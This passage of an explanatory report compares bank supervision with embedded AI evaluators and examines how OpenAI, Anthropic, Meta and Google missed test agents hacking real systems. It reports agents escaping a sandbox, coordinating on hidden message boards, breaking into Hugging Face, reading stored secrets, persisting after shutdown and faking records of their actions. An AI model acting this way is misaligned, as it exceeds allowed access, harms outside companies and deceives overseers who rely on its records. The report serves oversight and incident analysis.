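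The privacy objection is that the system collects information about millions of people who aren't suspected of anything. The original plan called for names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers in a database that thousands of regulatory staff might use and hackers would want to steal. The SEC let the exchanges drop Social Security numbers and birth dates in 2020, and Americans' names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it approved changes that let the exchanges delete the personal details already in the system and stop collecting such details for foreigners and companies too.

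Regulators who find a suspicious pattern must now ask the broker who the customer is. Brokers generally have ten business days to answer a blue-sheet request, and blue sheets do not contain the trail's codes, so staff must do extra work to match the two sets of records. For an investigation that lasts months, this seems a small burden to accept in return for not keeping a central file on every investor. It would matter more if regulators needed to identify a trader during a crisis, but the trail was already too slow for that.

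Who should pay for the trail is also in dispute. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the arrangement for dividing the cost between exchanges and brokers. The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026 that ends brokers' fees in March 2028, and opponents promptly challenged it in court too. A separate lawsuit disputes the SEC's authority to require the trail at all. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade group, blames flawed governance for insular decisions and large cost overruns in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. Each exchange has a vote on the committee that runs the trail. In 2025, four groups of related exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes, and brokers had none.

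On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the 2012 rule that created the trail, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The trail would continue, but the SEC would take it over from 29 exchanges and associations and run it with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data directly to the SEC or an organization it chose. The public has until January 25, 2027 to comment, and the SEC has given no date for a final decision. Until then, the existing system stays in place, without the personal details.

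The change might make one body clearly responsible for the trail's cost and quality. It would also make the trail depend on annual budgets, and Congress may be less willing to pay for it when no recent crash has shown why it is needed.

The proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time and to check them before the market opens. That is at least 20 times stricter than the rules in 2010. But two clocks that meet the standard can still differ by up to 100 milliseconds, and the steepest part of the E-mini's fall lasted five milliseconds. Firms' records alone would often be too imprecise to show who acted first in an event that short.

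### Have regulators explained later events faster?

The record since 2010 shows no clear improvement. On October 15, 2014, the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds plunged and rebounded within about 12 minutes, with no news to explain it. Nine months later, a joint report by five government agencies found no single cause. The agencies' investigation was hard partly because Treasury bonds trade in a separate market that had no equivalent of the planned audit trail.

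Stocks should be a fairer test. After hundreds of shares and funds swung wildly on the morning of August 24, 2015, SEC staff published an analysis in about four months, slightly faster than in 2010. Their report on the January 2021 surge in shares of GameStop, a video game retailer, took almost nine months, even though they could use data from the partly built audit trail. These intervals are an imperfect measure because an agency may understand an event long before it publishes a report. The GameStop report also covered weeks of trading and the policy implications, which was a larger job than reconstructing one afternoon in 2010.

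The quickest explanations have come from organizations that could find the cause in their own systems. On January 24, 2023, more than 250 stocks opened at erratic prices on the New York Stock Exchange because their usual opening auctions had not run. By the next day, the exchange had traced the problem to a manual error involving its backup system, without having to collect records from dozens of competitors or work out whose timestamps were right.

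Even with real-time access to every order, SEC staff probably could not have explained the flash crash as it happened. The steepest decline began shortly after 2:40 p.m. and reached bottom in the futures market at about 2:45, which would have given them roughly five minutes. CFTC staff already had good records of the futures market and still needed days to identify the large seller. In five minutes, SEC staff could realistically have recognized only that buyers were disappearing, and only if they had decided beforehand what that would look like and what to do about it.

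## What do inspectors working inside a firm notice, and what do they miss?

SEC staff studied the flash crash from outside the trading firms, so they had to ask for most of the records. Many supervisors of the largest US banks work in the banks' own offices, so they are closer to events. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic cited this arrangement as a precedent for placing outside evaluators in AI companies. Supervisors inside banks have often noticed serious weaknesses before a disaster, but have been much less successful at getting banks to fix them in time.

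### How supervisors work inside a bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own them and some state-chartered banks. Both agencies assign a permanent team of examiners to each large bank. The examiners read internal risk reports, meet managers and conduct planned examinations of particular activities. By law, an OCC examiner may look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

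When examiners find a weakness, they send the bank a written finding, called a "matter requiring attention" or, if more urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank proposes a remedy, and the examiners close the finding once they have checked that the remedy works. They also rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay customers who want their money back) and sensitivity to market changes. A poor rating can restrict a bank's growth.

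If a bank does not fix its problems, the agency can ask it to sign an informal agreement called a memorandum of understanding. The next step is a formal order, and a bank that disobeys one risks fines. In an extreme case, the authority that granted the bank's charter can close it.

These steps give a bank time to dispute a finding or correct the problem, and they stop a single examiner from imposing large costs on a hunch. Most of this process is secret, partly because news of a bad rating could make depositors rush to withdraw their money.

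### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, as customers deposited far more than it could lend. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits had no federal insurance, so most customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

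The Federal Reserve (2023), which was the bank's primary federal supervisor, published a review of its own work seven weeks after SVB failed. The main steps were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on how SVB manages liquidity |
| May 2022 | They issue three more, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | They downgrade SVB's management and begin work on a memorandum of understanding |
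| November 2022 | They issue a finding on how SVB measures interest-rate risk |
| March 8, 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital |
| March 9, 2023 | Customers withdraw about $42 billion |
| March 10, 2023 | Customers try to withdraw another $100 billion, and California's regulator closes the bank |

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had seen much of what was wrong, including weak stress tests, poor plans for raising cash in an emergency, and a board that did not understand the bank's risks.

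The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable SVB had become as it grew. Examiners continued to rate the bank's liquidity as satisfactory after issuing six findings about it. SVB had also exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk at times since 2017, but examiners issued no finding on the subject until November 2022.

They were also slow to act on what they did understand. The memorandum was still unfinished when SVB failed, about seven months after work on it began. The reviewers called the approach "too deliberative" and described supervisors who kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus, much like the executives at Presidential and Omicron. SVB's growth added to the delay, because in 2021 the bank moved into a group of larger banks with stricter supervision, and its first full assessment under the new standards came only in August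 2022.

SVB lost about a quarter of its deposits on March 9. A procedure that takes months could not have responded to that, and even a very fast one would have helped little by then, so supervisors had to act earlier. When they issued the first liquidity findings, the Federal Reserve was four months away from raising interest rates, and SVB could still have sold long-term bonds at a much smaller loss. By the time they began the memorandum, much of the loss on the bonds had already occurred. An agreement might still have made SVB arrange emergency cash, but it would not have restored the bonds' value.

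The causes are partly in dispute. The Federal Reserve's reviewers blamed a cultural shift toward less assertive supervision and changes adopted in 2019 that had exempted all but the biggest banks from the strictest scrutiny. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog called such conclusions about supervisors the review's most interesting but also its "most nebulous". Michael Barr, who led the review, also had an interest in its conclusions because, as KQED pointed out, he had replaced the official who oversaw the 2019 changes.

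The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, puts more blame on inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate increases. Those increases explain why SVB's bonds lost value, but other banks faced the same rates and most survived. The increases also don't excuse supervisors who worked for the institution raising the rates.

### What JPMorgan did not show its examiners

The examiners at SVB had most of the relevant facts, but those at JPMorgan Chase lacked some in 2012, when the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on complex bets on whether companies would pay their debts. The bets were so large that other traders called the man placing them the "London Whale". He worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out.

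About 65 OCC examiners worked on site at JPMorgan, but a US Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the OCC learned how serious the problem with the bank's trades was only after newspapers reported on them in April 2012. The trading portfolio had tripled in three months, to $157 billion. The bank had left the portfolio's results out of regular reports to the OCC, and the traders had understated their losses by choosing favorable prices.

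The examiners had some warnings. The Chief Investment Office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and the bank sent the OCC notices of some of these breaches. In January the bank adopted a new formula that cut the office's measured risk by about half. The OCC was notified of this too, but did not investigate. The examiners also did not ask for reports that the bank had stopped sending, and like the commanders at Yarnell Hill, they did not treat silence as a warning.

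In 2014 the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that New York Fed staff had recognized the risks in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office and planned examinations of it in 2008 and 2010, but never carried them out. They also did not discuss their concerns with the OCC, which had examiners in the same bank. So part of the failure was poor coordination between the two agencies, which full disclosure by JPMorgan might not have prevented.

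### How examiners become deferential

In 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and described a culture in which people were afraid to speak up and sought agreement from so many colleagues that their findings often became weaker.

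Beim also found that examiners deferred to the banks. Many thought they needed a good relationship with a bank to get information from it, so they hesitated to challenge its managers. One employee told him that three weeks on the job had been enough to see the "capture" set in, meaning that supervisors were coming to share the bank's view.

His evidence is mainly interviews at one institution just after a disaster, when staff had good reason to explain why they had failed. But working inside a firm does pose a real difficulty. Being there every day helps examiners learn how the firm operates, but it also gives them colleagues they would rather not offend. Regulators try to limit this problem by moving senior examiners to another bank every few years, although this sacrifices some of the knowledge they have built up.

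### What Anthropic promised and what it has given

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow AI development, and noted that bank supervisors sometimes work alongside bank employees.

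Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the best argument for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its public release, but a dangerous model could cause harm inside the company well before then. The company's monitoring and its response to warnings also matter, and testers can't judge those by questioning a finished model. The argument is sound, although Apollo sells evaluations and so benefits if companies accept it.

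Anthropic's first announced partner was Accenture, a consulting company. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there was no settled way to fund them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, which makes its independence harder to judge.

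Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic gave the six team members company equipment and a place to work, but can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

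OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, partly to meet its commitments under a White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI decides which material each evaluator needs. METR, for example, will study misbehavior in a single large training run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It may publish claims based on what employees say only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so publicly.

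Preparing for inspection can itself turn up problems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The company found three and missed a fourth, which came to light only after staff began assembling records to share with METR.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

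In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR gave its opinion of that estimate on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

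The inspectors' best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train models to behave well. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk.

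METR's main reason for agreement will not last if models keep improving. Similarly, a bank examiner might conclude that a badly run bank was safe because it was still small. Anthropic already knew about some of the weaknesses in its evidence. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

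METR's reviewers had read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who relied on the published report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. They could not check METR's judgment against the missing examples, but they at least learned that those examples pointed toward weaker monitoring.

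Jurkovic and colleagues based this review only on Anthropic's internal report, under earlier terms that let the company veto publication or redact any part, so the review does not show what embedded evaluators can achieve. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A more thorough assessment followed on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR staff interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use.

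Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models of July 15 had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This opinion became public 113 days after July 15.

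The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public statement was consistent with the estimate but left out how close to two it was and how uncertain. An outsider could not have noticed the omission without access to the private report.

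Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February report and found several errors, including a missing survey answer that the company had counted as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence about the model.

In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about risk. This could reflect the kind of deference Beim described, or the risk may have been low each time. METR did publish its criticisms, whereas Beim's reluctant examiners mostly did not. A clearer test of METR's independence will come when it thinks Anthropic has seriously underestimated a risk.

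### How the two systems compare

| | Bank supervisors | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal right to records and staff | Whatever the company grants, which is more at Anthropic than at OpenAI |
| Expertise | Long experience and established measures | Strong technical knowledge but few settled measures |
| Independence | Government authority, with a risk of deference | No official authority, and often close ties to the companies |
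| Escalation | Formal steps that can take many months | No standard steps; publication may follow weeks or months later |
| Power to stop work | Can order a bank to stop unsafe practices, and some can close it | None |

Evaluators probably understand AI models better than most government officials do, but they have fewer standards to check them against than bank examiners, who can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make standardized safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Until there is, evaluators will have to rely heavily on judgment, and their verdicts will be hard to defend against a company that disagrees.

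Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. During the eleven-week assessment, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but accepted free use of the company's models.

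Gyges is right that METR could not supervise Anthropic as the OCC supervises a bank. Six people are also very few for a company of that size, when 65 examiners missed the growth of a single portfolio at JPMorgan. But Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its autumn reviews, which gave the public information that Anthropic's own report had not.

Bank supervisors also follow up on what they find, and normally keep a finding open until someone has checked the fix. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

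Legal power did not make supervisors act quickly at SVB, so giving evaluators the same power might not be enough. They would also need to decide in advance which findings require action, and how soon. But without any power, an evaluator who finds an urgent danger can only try to persuade the company or warn the public, and a warning may have to leave out the evidence that would make it credible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal law. For now, companies grant them access voluntarily, and METR has acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing a company's redactions.

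## How did AI companies miss what their own agents were doing?

In late July 2026, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research into its offices to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. During a test of hacking skills, the agents had escaped their closed environment and entered the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI found out nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. But some of its employees had seen agents get around similar restrictions about eight weeks earlier, and others had looked into an alert about them in June.

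### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the most the models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could fetch software from a shared internal store. Agents began leaving messages for each other there, and some got onto the internet.

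METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

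Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI (2026) said at first that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

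### What OpenAI's staff knew

| Date | What staff saw | How they read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not explained | The news did not reach the leaders of the July response |
| June 27 | An alert about suspicious network activity | They traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board | Advised that the test need not stop |
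| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of the software store | A security breach in one internal service | Rebuilt the store and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unidentified AI system | A possible risk to OpenAI's own data | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | A problem inside OpenAI, linked to ExploitGym | Began stopping the test the same day |
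| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

By June 27, two groups at OpenAI had come across the message board. Yet according to the technical report, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident eight days later were unaware of the board and its significance. The June responders were presumably close to those leaders, since both groups dealt with security alerts. The FBI had a similar problem before September 11, when it failed to bring together information that its own staff held.

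The sighting in May was perhaps the most valuable warning, because OpenAI was still training the research model that later led the attack. OpenAI later found that training sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and that agents' unauthorized sharing of information grew more serious over one training run. If the people in charge of training had understood the message board in May, they could have closed it before the model learned to rely on boards like it, whereas by July they would also have had to retrain the model.

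OpenAI has not said which team saw the message board in May, whom the team told or how serious it thought the matter was. The behavior may have looked too ordinary to report. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem that it constantly works to fix, and most of it consists of looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code. An employee who saw an agent reach the internet could easily have assumed it was cheating of this kind.

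### "Not required" on June 27

The June alert is harder to excuse. OpenAI's security tool detected the activity, and the staff on duty identified the test, found the message board and saw that agents were using the software store to move around the network. They still advised that stopping the test was "not required".

The technical report gives no reason for this advice. ExploitGym is a test of hacking, so signs of hacking may have seemed less alarming once the responders knew they came from it. But the responders still needed to know whether the agents were attacking the practice targets in their tasks or OpenAI's real systems, and their own findings pointed to the real systems. Agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before, but nobody discovered this until the store broke down nine days later.

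On July 5 the responders took the store offline, removed the agents' passwords, blocked the weakness the agents had used, and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. The next day they told the store's developer about the flaw. These were sensible software repairs, but they left the agents with impossible tasks and every incentive to look for help. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart, and a new message board appeared 16 hours after that.

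Quick action did not help much because the responders understood only part of the problem. For the same reason, it is doubtful that stopping the test on June 27 would have been enough. If staff had drawn the same conclusions then that they drew on July 5, they might have patched the store, restarted the test and had the same trouble a week earlier.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within a few days, although it happened largely over a weekend. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model they used. OpenAI had all the records of the agents but did not know about the attack.

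OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and its investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's software store. When the companies compared these details, they saw that they were probably investigating the same event.

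This was a small overlap of the kind Endsley and Jones describe. The companies needed to compare only a few names and credentials, not their full records. Exchanging them on July 17 might have saved three days, though the main attack was over by then. Activity had fallen sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face, so it did not stop it.

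### Two weeks to respond

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees the message board (about May 26) | OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face (July 20) | About 55 days |
| The June 27 alert | Agents first run commands at Hugging Face (July 11) | 14 days |
| Agents take control of the software store (June 26) | Responders discover it (July 5) | 9 days |
| Agents regain internet access (July 8) | The alert that starts the investigation (July 19) | 11.5 days |
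| Agents first run commands at Hugging Face (July 11) | The same alert (July 19) | 8 days |
| The July 19 alert | Staff begin stopping the test | 5 hours 34 minutes |

At Hugging Face, the agents went from controlling one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, faster than any committee could have responded. That speed explains why the damage spread so quickly once the attack began, but not why OpenAI was unprepared, because OpenAI had 14 days between the June alert and the break-in, enough time to meet many times.

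The eight-day detection lag could also have been much longer. The agents triggered the July 19 alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems, not by breaking into Hugging Face. If they had attacked only Hugging Face, OpenAI might not have learned about the break-in until Hugging Face traced it to OpenAI.

An alert went off at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but staff didn't begin stopping the test until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI then spent several more days finding copies of the research model and its close relatives. It reported them all shut down by July 23, but found another one running on July 29.

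### How convincing is OpenAI's explanation?

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, along with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company blames gaps in monitoring, poor communication between teams, and agent behavior that did not fit its usual categories of security and safety incidents. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some of the early warnings "could have triggered an earlier response". The shorter account uses "should" instead of "could", which comes closer to admitting a mistake.

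The lack of monitoring explains only part of the failure. OpenAI already had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors for its review, which would make the incident easier to catch. Staff did receive an alert two weeks before the break-in, so another would have helped only if somebody had responded to it differently.

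Poor communication is a better explanation, but OpenAI establishes only that the leaders did not know, not why. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Mowshowitz (2026, blogging as thezvi) complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* of "a distinct lack of self-reflection, especially about decision making and safety culture".

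This criticism seems fair. The technical report ends with a timeline that gives the agents' actions to the minute but leaves out the May sighting, the June 27 decision and the July 7 restart. Those appear only in a few sentences of the text. OpenAI's first public statement, on July 21, mentioned none of them and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but the statement made the company look more vigilant than it had been. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

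METR and Redwood could not fill these gaps. OpenAI limited their investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, and OpenAI's own response was out of scope, so they did not examine the May sighting or ask why staff let the test continue in June. Several OpenAI researchers did tell them that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. That fits OpenAI's account but does not establish when those researchers found out.

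The investigation is much stronger on the agents' behavior. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke with nine researchers and obtained about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first supplied about 285 of these records. It shared more after METR pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR said that any removals important to the conclusions are noted in the report.

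METR disclosed other weaknesses in its investigation. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting them back, and this affected some of their drafting and editing choices. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. METR found no case of the agents lying but could not rule it out.

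Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called on OpenAI for "radical transparency" on July 25, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to keep a log of such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst ones. Such an investigation could resemble the inquiry into the Columbia accident, which traced each request for photographs of the shuttle. Nobody has published a comparable account of June 27, so it is not known whether anyone at OpenAI argued for stopping the test.

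### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI has since changed how it handles such alerts. Its monitoring system is supposed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behavior, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to stop every test of a given type at once, and eventually wants serious cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

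The most important change is the new rule that responders need a good reason to let a test continue. In June, the test continued because they saw no need to stop it. The rule brings OpenAI closer to the Navy's practice on aircraft carriers and further from NASA's before the Columbia accident.

On July 19, the rule could have led staff to pause the test half an hour after the alert, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. Its effect on June 27 is harder to predict, since OpenAI might not have classed that alert as serious. Responders might also have dismissed the alert as false after tracing it to a test, even though the test had caused a real problem.

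OpenAI is also writing a protocol for models that act against its intentions. It will define which behavior staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. Unauthorized coordination between agents is among the proposed triggers, so the protocol should cover a sighting like the one in May. The rule on restarts addresses the decision of July 7, but the person who approves a restart also needs to know what other teams have seen. In August much of this was still a plan, though OpenAI had paused some of its training.

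False alarms may weaken the new rules. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone, and if many of them trigger false alarms, staff will get used to finding reasons not to pause. Something similar had already happened at Anthropic, which admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives.

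### Break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began searching 141,006 test runs on July 23 and stopped all hacking tests that day. By the next day they had found three cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations, the earliest in April. Anthropic began notifying the victims on July 27 and published its findings three days later.

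Anthropic found these cases about a day after it started looking, but the earliest had by then gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. In one case, a public software library had automatically removed a malicious program that Claude had uploaded, but the removal did not alert Anthropic.

Anthropic had been watching its employees' AI agents more closely than its tests, especially tests run by outside companies. For most tests, it only checked a sample of the records afterward. The three cases involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Whoever read the record would then have had to recognize that the target was real.

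The fourth incident took longest to discover. It happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's understanding of the incidents also changed. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because it had told Claude that the tests were simulations without internet access. On September 9, 41 days later, it concluded that the models had also discounted strong evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless. It regretted making such firm claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. Anthropic was probably still right to publish early, since the victims needed to know and other companies could start checking their own tests.

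All four tests came from the same outside company, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, the machines had an open internet connection that neither firm knew about, although both partners in a hacking test need to know whether the machines are online.

On August 5, nine days after Anthropic had told Irregular about its findings, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Meta also blamed an Irregular configuration error, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguished these errors from the OpenAI case, in which agents found their own way onto the internet. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. But it would not give further details of what its model had done, WUWM (2026) reported,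 so outsiders could not tell how long Meta had taken to notice.

In September, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies (Willison, 2026). A company can evidently go months without noticing such an event until another company's announcement gives it a reason to look. OpenAI's nine days were short by comparison, but its agents were much easier to notice because hundreds of them were working together and attacking the company's own systems.

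### Where the likeness to earlier failures ends

The June decision most resembles NASA's handling of the foam strike on Columbia. In both cases the organization detected something unusual, began to investigate, and had about two weeks before the worst happened. Both were reassured because they took the event for something familiar, which for OpenAI's responders was a routine test. The July repairs were more like those at Knight Capital, where technicians also acted before they understood the cause, although OpenAI's repairs fixed a real fault.

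Fixing the known fault is often enough with ordinary equipment, such as a damaged wing, but capable agents can look for a way around the fix. When OpenAI closed one route, its agents found another within about a day. Responders therefore also need to ask what the agents were trying to achieve and what else they might try.

Agents can also interfere with the evidence. METR found that roughly 7% of the records it examined contained faked actions, in which an agent made it look as though it had run a different command. All the examples it found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the records its own monitors see. Investigators have dealt with unreliable records before, since JPMorgan's traders also misled their supervisors. But an AI company may depend on an agent's own written reasoning to learn what the agent was doing, which makes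 any tampering more serious.

The other difference is that OpenAI could safely pause its work. Columbia's crew could not stay in orbit, and a fire crew cannot pause a wildfire to talk things over. Stopping ExploitGym on June 27 would have delayed OpenAI's research somewhat, but nobody would have been in danger while staff worked out what the agents were doing.

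## Which measurements show how fast AI is changing?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on an unreleased model, so most people who wanted to know what such agents could do had only test results for older models. Measurements of AI progress differ in how old they are when outsiders see them and in who decides whether to share them.

| Indicator | Who controls it | When outsiders see it |
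|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Outside researchers, who estimate it | Often before the chips have trained a model |
| Companies' figures on their own research | The companies | When the companies choose |
| Scores on public benchmarks | Test designers write the tests, but companies often run them | Usually when a model comes out, which may be long after its developer began using it |
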